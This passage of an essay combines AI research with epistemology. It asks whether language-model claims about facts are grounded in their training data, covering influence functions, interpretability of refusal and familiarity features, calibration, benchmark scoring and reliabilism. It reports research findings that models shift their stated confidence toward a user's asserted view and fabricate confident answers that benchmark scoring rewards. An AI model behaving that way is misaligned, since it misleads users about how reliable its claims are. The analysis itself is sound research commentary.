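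*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, a 2026 study of a model trained further on Persian text, reports much the same pattern. The model still got many facts right after sentences that named both subject and answer were removed. Removing a similar amount of text but leaving the evidence in place made almost no difference, so the amount of text removed doesn't explain the effects of deletion.

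Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with and without the relevant sentences. For a model trained on Wikipedia, deleting them lowered accuracy on 3,221 facts by 3.2 points, from 20.5%. This net figure understates the change. The full model had learned about 660 of the facts, and the model trained on the reduced text failed on 261 of those, or about 40%, but it got many others right that the full model had missed. Part of the reason is that the test was multiple choice. With less text about Warsaw, for example, the model was less likely to pick it over Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The 40% is a rough figure because some answers would have changed with any retraining, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once.

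They then applied influence functions to the facts that had depended on the deleted text. Only 19% of the ten most influential sentences named both the subject and the answer, while 66% named just one. Sentences naming just one may have mattered, because the deleted text included such sentences when the name was fairly rare. Still, the result suggests that an influence function can easily miss the sentences a fact came from, so we should be careful about concluding from a low TrackStar score that a passage played no role.

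Even if a passage taught the model a date, the model may not have learned what happened on that date. According to *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), models given further training on new facts tend to learn which words appear together instead of the relation between them. They can then answer simple questions but struggle to use the fact in reasoning. A model that had learned only that "Brekke" and "14 March" go together might have given the same answer even if the obituary had said she *died* on 14 March. The obituary would then have caused the answer without being a reason for it, much as seeing Sylvia caused Plantinga's man to believe that his leg hurt.

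### Tools that look for a source

Several newer tools trace outputs to sources, but most of them don't show whether the model based its claim on those sources. OLMoTrace, by Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), searches trillions of training tokens for word-for-word matches with parts of a model's answer. It uses a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so a program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. OLMoTrace then ranks the matching documents by keywords.

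A match shows that the words were in the corpus, but the model may have produced them for other reasons. For example, "was born on 14 March" must appear on pages about thousands of people. A paraphrase of the source may not match at all. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did poorly on code passages longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables, because each new name broke up the match.

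Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) deal with paraphrase in *DataDignity*. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopaedia-style articles about people, places and things that don't exist, then further trained nine existing models on them. They asked questions and tried to identify the article behind each answer. To make this harder, they disguised some of the questions and added decoy articles that shared the subject and much of the wording but lacked the key fact.

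The best of eleven standard search methods put a correct source in its top ten results 37.3% of the time, and a program that Li and colleagues trained for the task did so 52.2% of the time. That is a real improvement, but the program still fails on nearly half the answers, even in a corpus of only a few thousand invented articles and their variants. Li and colleagues ask which document supports an answer and treat what caused the answer as a separate question. Their design brings the two questions closer together, since a model could hardly have learned about an invented person from any other source.

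DebugLM more directly trains the model to output the source of its answer. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) labeled each of five datasets used in post-training. When a developer adds a special marker to a question, the model answers and then gives the label of the dataset it supposedly drew on. The label was right about 96% of the time.

This is weaker evidence about causes than it sounds. Mo and colleagues trained a separate, smaller model to sort answers by dataset, and it was right about 98% of the time without access to the first model's internals. The datasets cover subjects as different as medical advice and fictional authors, so an answer's topic is often enough to identify its dataset. When the answers were single letters, several of the external methods failed and DebugLM kept most of its accuracy, but it still had the question as input. Naming a dataset is also much less specific than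 naming a single document, such as an obituary.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start from a model's output and look for the training data that influenced it. They briefly train the model towards that output, and also away from it, and see which training passages it then predicts better or worse. They report better results than earlier methods but still call the question of which data most influenced an output a "fundamental open problem".

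### Recall and guessing inside the network

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) study how the network arrives at an answer instead of studying the corpus. If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have learned where the author was born, or it may have guessed from her Swedish-sounding name.

They collected separate examples of recall, rules of thumb and guesses for three older models, GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama 2. For recall, they used facts about subjects with many Wikipedia readers, where the model was right under several phrasings and neither the name nor the wording hinted at the answer. For rules of thumb, they used invented people whose names suggest a country, since the model can't have learned anything about them. Guesses were answers of the right type that changed with the phrasing.

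To see which parts of the network mattered, Saynova and colleagues scrambled its internal numbers for the subject's name, then restored them at one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. The important places for recall were in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name, while those for guesses and rules of thumb were in the late layers, at the end of the prompt. So the network doesn't handle all correct answers alike, as Kallay and Gehrman's argument would suggest. Earlier researchers had studied recall using 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL got right, but Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of those answers probably came from rules of thumb.

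Another mechanism affects whether a chatbot answers at all. In a 2025 study on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic examined its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept, and traced how the features strengthen or weaken one another. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. It didn't recognise the name and replied that it couldn't find a record of him. When they gave the same model an unfinished sentence about Batkin, outside a conversation format, it continued with "pickleball".

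In a conversation, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the refusal, and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess.

The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they held back the refusal even though the model couldn't recall a paper. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.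 The corpus must contain a lot of text about Karpathy. That text helped switch off the refusal and made a deep-learning paper a natural guess, but none of it supported the claim that he wrote this one.

This plausibly explains one kind of confident fabrication, but the explanation is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan.

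Other models have similar signals. *Do I Know This Entity?* found that adjusting one could make a chatbot refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The signal already existed in the base model, so post-training seems to have repurposed it. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve more recent models on Polish people and places. Only Gemma-4-12B tended to decline questions. Adjusting its familiarity signal could raise refusals on well-known subjects from 24% to 100%, or lower them on unknown subjects from 73% to zero.

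However, a model that can tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones doesn't necessarily answer more cautiously about the unfamiliar ones. Qwen3-14B's internal activity also distinguished real names from invented ones, yet the model answered questions about obscure Polish subjects confidently and was nearly always wrong. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that some models decline to answer when they don't recognise a person, while others always produce a confident biography.

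A model may also recall a detail that didn't come from any source. During post-training, models generate practice answers and learn from the successful ones, which can contain made-up details. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that models became more likely to choose such a detail after they had generated it, even when they could abstain. So a model could recall a date for Brekke that it had made up itself.

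### How far the charge holds

The charge is false if it covers everything a model gets right. Removing the relevant text stops models from learning facts they would otherwise have learned, and supplying it earlier makes them learn those facts sooner. The travellers' mirage didn't depend on the water in this way. Kallay and Gehrman's charge is much more plausible for obscure subjects, where a model often gets the answer from a name or a common pattern even though the corpus may contain better evidence. They could also reply that it isn't enough for the obituary to cause the claim, because the model would also have to treat it as a reason. These experiments don't settle whether models do so, though their tendency to learn which words go together gives the reply some support.

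Nobody can yet say how common each case is in the largest models. The deletion experiments used models with at most 7 billion weights, while Hohensinner and colleagues mention a 2025 model with a trillion. TrackStar's index for 160 billion tokens took up 87 terabytes, so an index of the 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb would take up about 8,000 terabytes at the same level of detail, and a larger model might need more detail. The hope that influence and support converge with scale is based on three models, the largest of which has 8 billion weights.

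Outsiders can't run these tests on the leading chatbots because the developers keep the training data secret. They can ask such a model for Brekke's birthday repeatedly, but they can't remove the obituary from the training data and ask again.

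## Does a model's confidence track its support?

Outsiders can still ask a model the same question repeatedly to see how it spreads its probability over the possible answers. A model asked three times for Kalai's birthday gave three different dates, whereas one that had learned the date would presumably have given it each time. If models were confident only where their training data support a claim, anyone could spot the unsupported claims without seeing the data. How close models come to this depends on whether "confidence" means the probability of the words, the certainty the model states, or its tone.

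### Reading the probabilities

Researchers usually test a model's probabilities for calibration, which is how closely they match how often its claims are true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that the larger models they tested were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The model only has to output a letter on these questions, which avoids the problem that one claim can be worded many ways. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and measured the probability it gave to "True".

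They also trained models to predict their own chance of answering a question correctly. The predicted probability went up when the prompt included a relevant source document, an early sign that a model's confidence can respond to evidence.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) handle wording differently in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They draw several answers to the same question, and a language model sorts these into groups that share a meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. Semantic entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups:

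$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of the probability that falls in group $c$. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" form a single group, so the entropy is 0. The three different birthdays given for Kalai form three groups, each with a third of the probability, so the entropy is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Ten samples with ten different dates would give about 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

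Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. It misses errors that a model makes every time. If a model has learned 11 March from newspapers that all got Brekke's birthday wrong, every sample will give 11 March and the entropy will be 0. The low entropy correctly suggests that the model has support for the date, even though the date is wrong.

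Other consistent answers have little or no support. A model may give the same fake reference every time, or always guess "Sweden" from a Swedish-sounding name.

Consistent errors seem to matter more as models improve. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 recent models 544 elementary questions, six times each. More than half the questions included an image, such as a photograph of coffee mugs in which the model had to count the ones without steam. From the six tries, they estimated how often a model would answer correctly at least once in four tries and how often it would answer correctly all four times.

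| Model | Right at least once in four tries | Right all four times | Sometimes right, sometimes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, the best | 97.9% | 97.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest | 83.6% | 52.6% | 31.0% |

The last column is the difference between the other two. Asking Flash-Lite again would expose many of its errors. GPT-6.2 Astra makes far fewer errors, but it is wrong in all four tries on about 2% of the questions. Asking again would expose those errors only if the wrong answers differed from each other. This test mostly measures seeing and counting, so the results may be different for recalled facts.

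### When the evidence is in the prompt

Researchers can't easily vary the support for a claim in a secret training corpus, but they can vary it in the prompt. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, questions with different kinds of evidence. In some of the evidence, which they call coincidental, the right answer came from a guess, a vague memory or bad reasoning, much as William was right about his coin.

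These are the results for GPT-4o on 200 school-level science questions:

| Text added to the question | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| A sound supporting passage | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| A coincidental route to the right answer | 90.2% | 88% |
| A passage about something else | 86.1% | 70% |

GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 15 points with the coincidental text, so it evidently took answers from text that gave poor grounds for them. Its stated confidence didn't rise. Kim and colleagues conclude that models handle such evidence badly, because their confidence doesn't reflect how unreliable the evidence is. But the unchanged confidence could also be read in the model's favor, since a lucky guess shouldn't make anyone more confident. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-4o's stated confidence followed the quality of the reasoning it was shown better than the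 correctness of its answers. Faulty working that ended in the right answer lowered its stated confidence from 92% to 83%, even as its accuracy rose from 24% to 54%.

The other two measures of confidence, the probability of the words and how often repeated samples agreed, did less well. Kim and colleagues found that coincidental evidence raised confidence slightly by both measures, as sound evidence does. This is roughly what one would expect if the measures depend mainly on whether an answer appears in the text, and little on how anyone arrived at it.

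The models also stated higher confidence when the evidence came from a reputable authority than when it came from an anonymous online post, although both versions contained the correct answer. But the prompt named the source, and facts stored in a model's weights aren't labeled with their sources, so this result doesn't show that a model would be less sure of a date it had learned from an anonymous post.

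### Asking for a number while the user insists

A model's stated confidence also depends on what the user claims to know. In *AssertBench*, Lee and Chowdhary (2025) tested seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 2,000 statements that fact-checkers had matched to supporting evidence. They presented each statement in three framings, in which the user claimed to know it was correct, claimed to know it was incorrect, or admitted to not knowing. The model had to agree or disagree, without abstaining, and state as a percentage how likely its answer was to be right.

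Most of the models shifted towards the user's view. The accuracy of o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, was over 35% higher than with the neutral wording when the user said the statement was true, and nearly 30% lower when the user said it was false. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an exception, did better than with the neutral wording whether the user said the statement was true or false.

Changing one's verdict in this way can be reasonable, since someone with no idea whether a statement is true might side with a person who claims to know, whichever way that person leans. But they shouldn't then say they are 90% sure. Lee and Chowdhary compared the models' stated confidence with how often their answers were right. For every model, the mismatch was smallest when the user was right and largest when the user was wrong. The difference was about 15 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 68 for o3-mini.

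Part of that difference comes from the design. All the statements are true, so a model that always agreed with the user and reported 90% confidence would be off by 10 points when the user was right and by 90 points when the user was wrong. That is a difference of 80 points, and o3-mini's was fairly close.

The models' stated confidence gave some indication of whether they would later change their verdicts. Under the neutral wording, o3-mini's confidence averaged about 89% for statements on which it later kept to one verdict and about 71% for those on which it switched. The averages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 81% and 78%, while GPT-4o-mini was more confident on average of the statements on which it switched. However, six of the seven models were more consistent about statements they had misjudged under the neutral wording than about those they had judged correctly.

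The training data behind each statement were the same under all three framings, so a confidence figure that changes with the user's opinion can't be measuring only the support in the data. All seven models are now old, and newer ones may be less affected by the user's opinion.

A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated even when its claims are false. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error. If all its answers were right and it still stated 0%, it would never hallucinate but would have the worst possible calibration.

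### Answers that should have come with a qualification

Most people don't ask a chatbot to give its confidence as a percentage, so they have to go by how the answer sounds. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began to test this with ordinary questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The five criteria included whether a chatbot expressed uncertainty and whether it gave materially the same answer over time. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

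Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions. Most of the faults Full Fact describes are missing qualifications. Chatbots sometimes presented old information as current. Several gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

Such an answer may have good support as a claim about England, but the chatbot's claim is broader than the evidence supports, as with the old pages about Brekke's workshop. An answer that changes from Sunday to Monday is harder to interpret, because the chatbot may have found different pages in a web search, or the company may have updated the chatbot.

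Kelly and colleagues looked at tone more systematically, by having a language model read wrong answers and mark those that expressed doubt or offered alternatives. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. When a second language model repeated the exercise, the rates were 26%, 10% and 6%. The exact rates depend on which model does the marking, but the companies ranked in the same order both times, and most wrong answers from each company contained no hedge.

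This doesn't show that Anthropic's models have a better sense of when they are wrong. Kelly and colleagues didn't mark which answers were correct, so those models might hedge more often in general. Hedging helps readers identify wrong answers only if it is more common on wrong answers than on right ones.

### Why guessing pays

Models could perhaps admit doubt more often than they do, but most tests reward them for not doing so. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns nothing, a guess is worth 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" is worth nothing. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess is worth

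$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$$

and the model should abstain. More generally, let $p$ be the chance of being right and $L$ the penalty for an error. A guess is worth $p - (1-p)L$ on average, and abstaining is worth 0. Guessing pays when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

The threshold $t$ is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. With no penalty it is 0, so under plain accuracy even a 1 in 365 guess at a stranger's birthday scores better on average than abstaining. Giving $t$ points for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentive, because the scores differ only by a change of scale.

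Kalai and colleagues checked whether ten prominent benchmarks give credit for answering "I don't know". Nine gave none. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' questions on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations. So even on WildBench, a model could score lower for admitting that it didn't know than for giving an answer with errors.

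Developers use accuracy scores to choose between models and training methods, but these scores can mislead because they don't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and its GPT-5-mini got 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% incorrectly and abstained on most of the rest.

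*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) argues that single-answer scoring also ignores how a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, including abstaining. Two models that both output 3 July for Brekke's birthday get the same mark, even if one gave that date a probability of 0.9 and the other was guessing and gave it 0.003.

### Telling the model what an error costs

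Error penalties are an old idea, but they are usually applied only during scoring, after the test. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question itself. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

A test of the proposal used SimpleQA and four models to see whether each scoring method would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. With the safeguard, the model answers twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know". The table shows the average score per question without the safeguard, then with it.

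| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

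With no penalty, the score is just accuracy. In the usual setting, where the question doesn't mention scoring, the check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared about reported accuracy would leave the check out. The check improves every score once the question states the scoring rule.

The improvement in the no-penalty condition is partly due to the experiment's design. The instructions in that condition tell the model never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. That step could hardly reduce accuracy much.

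With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting the table's second column from its first gives the error rate. When the question didn't state the rule, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% of the questions to 9%, GPT-5's from 44% to 14%, Grok 4's from 47% to 15%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 30% to 20%.

Agreement between two answers tracks the truth to some extent. Between 63% (Claude Opus 4.5) and 87% (Gemini 3 Pro) of the answers that passed the check were right, compared with about a fifth to a third of those it removed. But the check still let through many false answers that the model gave twice, and semantic entropy would presumably miss these too.

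Stating the penalty had an effect even without the check. Grok 4's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question included the rule, and in nearly every case the models abstained more as the penalty increased. But they still didn't abstain enough with penalties of 3 and 9. All four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

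With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although the instructions told it to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. With a penalty of 9, both figures are 90%. The models were therefore overconfident in deciding when to answer, regardless of how confident their wording sounded.

The SimpleQA questions are unusually hard. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains that most had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate to be included. Models may judge their chances of being right better on easier questions. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be, so a model that follows a stated confidence threshold could still guess too often when the user doesn't give one.

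### How often are current models wrong?

Published error rates are hard to compare because they are shares of different things. The results for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA can be expressed in three ways:

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 21% | 77% |
| Questions the model answered | 57% | 79% |
| Questions the model did not get right | 25% | 97% |

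The middle row matters most to someone who already has a model's answer. GPT-5-mini seldom answers, but more than half of the answers it gives are wrong. Some tests report a version of this figure. According to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*, Google DeepMind's test of recalled facts separates plain accuracy from "attempted accuracy".

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses the share in the last row as the "hallucination rate" in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong, partial and missing answers. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Because correct answers are left out, a model that can answer few questions can still get a low rate by declining nearly all the others.

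Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on this test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score runs from −100 (all wrong) to 100 (all right), and declining to answer doesn't change the score. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, then Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of all the questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate counts those same wrong answers as a share of only the 21% of questions that the model didn't get right, which makes the rate about 57%.

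Models have improved quickly on such questions. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the original test in November 2025, it reported that leading models scored only slightly above 0. The current version is harder because it leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Longer answers give a model more chances to go wrong. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held conversations of several turns with models about law, medicine, research papers and code, starting from 950 questions, and told the models to cite sources for their factual claims. For every subject except code, a language model split the answers into claims, fetched the cited sources and checked the claims against them. About 60% of Claude Opus 4.5's checkable claims failed without web search, and about 30% failed with it.

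Those figures are shares of claims. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, so a true statement with an invented reference counts as one. Fan and colleagues also chose subjects in which niche details are common and matter. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5.

Error rates are much lower on *Humanity's First Exam*. GPT-6.2 Astra failed 2.2% of its attempts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite failed 31.3%. Individual human testers, working without tools, correctly answered 90.8% of the 136 questions from which Kelly and colleagues made the rest. The models' failures are mostly mistakes in perception, such as miscounting mugs, so they are weak evidence of whether a model will invent a birthday.

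| Test | Model | Error rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | about 12% | all questions |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | questions it did not get right |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 4% | questions it did not get right |
| HalluHard, no web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 60% | checkable claims with citations |
| HalluHard, with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 30% | checkable claims with citations |
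| Humanity's First Exam | GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | all attempts |

### Wrong answers with support, right answers without it

An accuracy score can't by itself show whether the training data supported an answer. Some of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* probably draw on a great deal of training text. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. For example, if a question changes the key condition of a famous riddle, a model may give the textbook answer. Its confidence is understandable, because thousands of pages support that answer, but only as an answer to the original riddle.

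*HalluHard* comes closer to measuring support because Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as a claim without grounds, whether or not it is true. They count reasoning errors and stale training data as separate problems. They ask for quotations to check the grounds, and treat a verified quotation as evidence that the model is drawing on the quoted document.

A correct reference seems to be good evidence that a claim is supported if the model has just found the page through a web search. Without a search it is weaker evidence, since a model can learn a claim from one paper and produce a correct reference to another. A missing reference doesn't show that the claim lacks support, because the corpus may support it and the model may only have failed to reproduce the source.

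Abstentions are another clue to a model's support. GPT-5-mini ordinarily declined 63.2% of SimpleQA questions and answered 16.0% correctly. When Kalai and colleagues told it that errors carried no penalty and that it should make its best guess, it declined only 1.5% and answered 21.8% correctly. About 9% of the extra answers were therefore right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without encouragement, so it had evidently been abstaining on the questions where it was weakest.

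But one in eleven is far better than blind guessing would achieve on questions like which years a particular person was vice president of Mexico. Many of the extra correct answers probably had some support, perhaps a half-learned fact or a pattern in the data. Others were lucky guesses, and plain accuracy gives them the same full credit.

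## Is being usually right enough for justification?

Language models are nearly always right about the capitals of well-known countries, but mostly wrong when told to guess at questions they would otherwise decline. For a reliabilist, justification depends on that difference in success rates. Reliabilism suits language models better than most theories of justification do, because it doesn't require a model to have reasons it can reflect on.

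### Goldman's proposal

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, started from bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, confused reasoning, hasty generalisation and guesswork. These often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to the truth. He concluded that the more reliable the process that caused a belief, the more justified the belief is. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified than someone who glimpses it from far away, because beliefs formed from distant glimpses are wrong more often. Goldman left the required success rate vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts it well above one half.

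Memory and reasoning need a slightly different standard, since they work on beliefs a person already has. Memory works properly when it preserves a belief accurately, even if the belief is false. Goldman therefore requires that such a process give mostly true results when it starts from true beliefs, and that the starting beliefs be justified. Justification then depends on a belief's whole history, so a belief that began with a good source can stay justified after the believer has forgotten the source.

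If we treat the weights as a memory of the corpus, the theory gives sensible results for Brekke's birthday. A model that retains 14 March from her obituary is justified. A model that retains 11 March from careful newspapers that she had misled is also justified, even though the date is false. A model that guesses 3 July is not justified.

But this stretches the theory, because a corpus isn't a set of beliefs and Goldman counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process. If we leave out the corpus, we can judge the network only by its success rate.

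Goldman also allows for defeaters. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that those memories are mostly invented. Jones goes on believing them. His memory is reliable, yet his beliefs no longer seem justified, because he has evidence that should have made him give them up. Goldman adds that a belief is unjustified if some other reliable process available to the person would have led them to drop it. He means thinking through evidence the person already has, not gathering more.

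Sampling three answers about Kalai's birthday seems closer to the first, since all three come from the same weights. A program that compared the three dates would withdraw all of them. It is hard to say whether this comparison is "available" to a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, and Goldman admits that the notion of availability is vague.

### Which process produced the answer?

Success rates belong to kinds of process, and any single event belongs to many kinds. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe a woman named Smith who looks out of a window and comes to believe there is a maple tree nearby. She has used vision, judged a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identified a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). These kinds of process have very different success rates, so reliabilists can't say whether her belief is justified until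 they say which kind counts.

Suppose a model guesses 14 March for Brekke and happens to be right. Suppose too that justification requires 80% success. With invented rates, the verdict depends entirely on the description:

| Description of the process | Answers that are right | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions | 90% | Yes |
| Recalling birthdays | 50% | No |
| Recalling the birthdays of obscure people | 2% | No |
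| Giving 14 March as Brekke's birthday | 100% | Yes |

The last rate is 100% only because she was born that day. If we describe "Paris" as an answer to a factual question, the model is right 90% of the time on answers of that kind. If we describe it as a recalled capital, the rate is higher, say 99.9%. "Paris" counts as justified under both descriptions, but how justified it is still depends on which one we use.

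Conee and Feldman object to picking the third row of this table just because we already know that the answer was a guess. They want a general rule that gives defensible verdicts without covertly relying on another theory. A "reliabilist" who recognised only two processes, believing on adequate evidence and believing on inadequate evidence, would get good results but would no longer be a reliabilist.

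Goldman suggested that the relevant processes should be neutral about content. Otherwise, "believing whatever the Pope asserts" would be a perfectly reliable process if the Pope were infallible. This requirement would exclude both the bottom row of the table and the birthday rows. The only process left would be answering factual questions, which makes the guess justified.

Very narrow descriptions fail in the opposite way. Suppose we count two processes as the same only if they share every cause of the belief, from the first input on. Conee and Feldman imagine Jones, who thinks that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches along the edge of a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and correctly says the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves with exactly those notches, his process never fails. Under this narrow description, his numerology is as reliable as an expert's knowledge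 of trees, and so would be a quirk of training that always gave Brekke the right date.

Lyons's *Algorithm and Parameters* offers the most promising reply for our purposes, which is to sort processes by how they compute. For example, multiplication can be done by three different algorithms: looking up the answer in a table, repeated addition, or the method taught in school. Lyons takes the relevant process to be the complete algorithm behind a belief together with its parameters, which are general variables, such as attention or drunkenness, that affect how the algorithm runs.

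Applied to a network, Lyons's proposal would separate recalling from guessing without mentioning capitals or birthdays. The experiments that found recall and guesswork in different parts of the network suggest that the two really do differ, and the strength of a familiarity signal might serve as a parameter. But Lyons can rely on decades of cognitive psychology, while nobody has a complete description of the algorithms inside a large language model. And if we describe the network at too low a level, it runs the same calculation for every token, which puts us back in the top row of the table.

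Michael Bishop replies that every theory of justification, not just reliabilism, needs a solution to the generality problem. *The specificity of the generality problem* (Conee, 2013) disputes this. Juan Comesaña points out that every theory needs an account of basing anyway, and proposes using it to identify the relevant process as believing this particular thing on the basis of that particular evidence. Tolly develops the idea further.

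This gives the right result for Brekke, since answering "14 March" on the basis of the obituary is a different process from answering "14 March" on the basis of nothing. But we then have to know what the answer was based on before we can look up the success rate of the process that produced it. A reliabilist who distinguishes processes this way therefore can't use a benchmark score to avoid asking what the answer was based on.

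### A calibrated guess is still a guess

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right. The probability it gives an answer might then seem to measure how justified that answer is.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 to each of 1,000 answers, and 300 of them are right. The model is perfectly calibrated on those answers, even though 700 of them are false. Goldman would class this process with guesswork. A weather forecaster who says there's a 30% chance of rain may be doing an excellent job, but one who announces rain on all such days will be wrong on most of them. The calibrated number could justify a claim about chances, such as "there's a 30% chance that it's 3 July", but a chatbot that outputs only the date leaves out the probability.

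High calibrated probabilities pass a reliabilist's threshold for justification. If a model gives 1,000 answers at 0.95 confidence and 950 are right, it is calibrated over the whole group. But suppose 900 of the answers are about capitals, of which 891 are right, and the other 100 are about obscure people, of which only 59 are right. The model is then far too confident about those 100. This is another case of the generality problem, because the model's reliability depends on which answers we count together. Even if the model were right 95% of the time in every such subgroup, some philosophers would deny that such a success rate is the right sort of basis for a belief.

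### The losing ticket and the gatecrasher

Someone who holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets has overwhelming evidence that it will lose. Yet before the draw, most people hesitate to say flatly that it will. They will say that it lost once they see that its number isn't in a newspaper's list of winning numbers, even though newspapers presumably misprint such lists more often than once in a million times.

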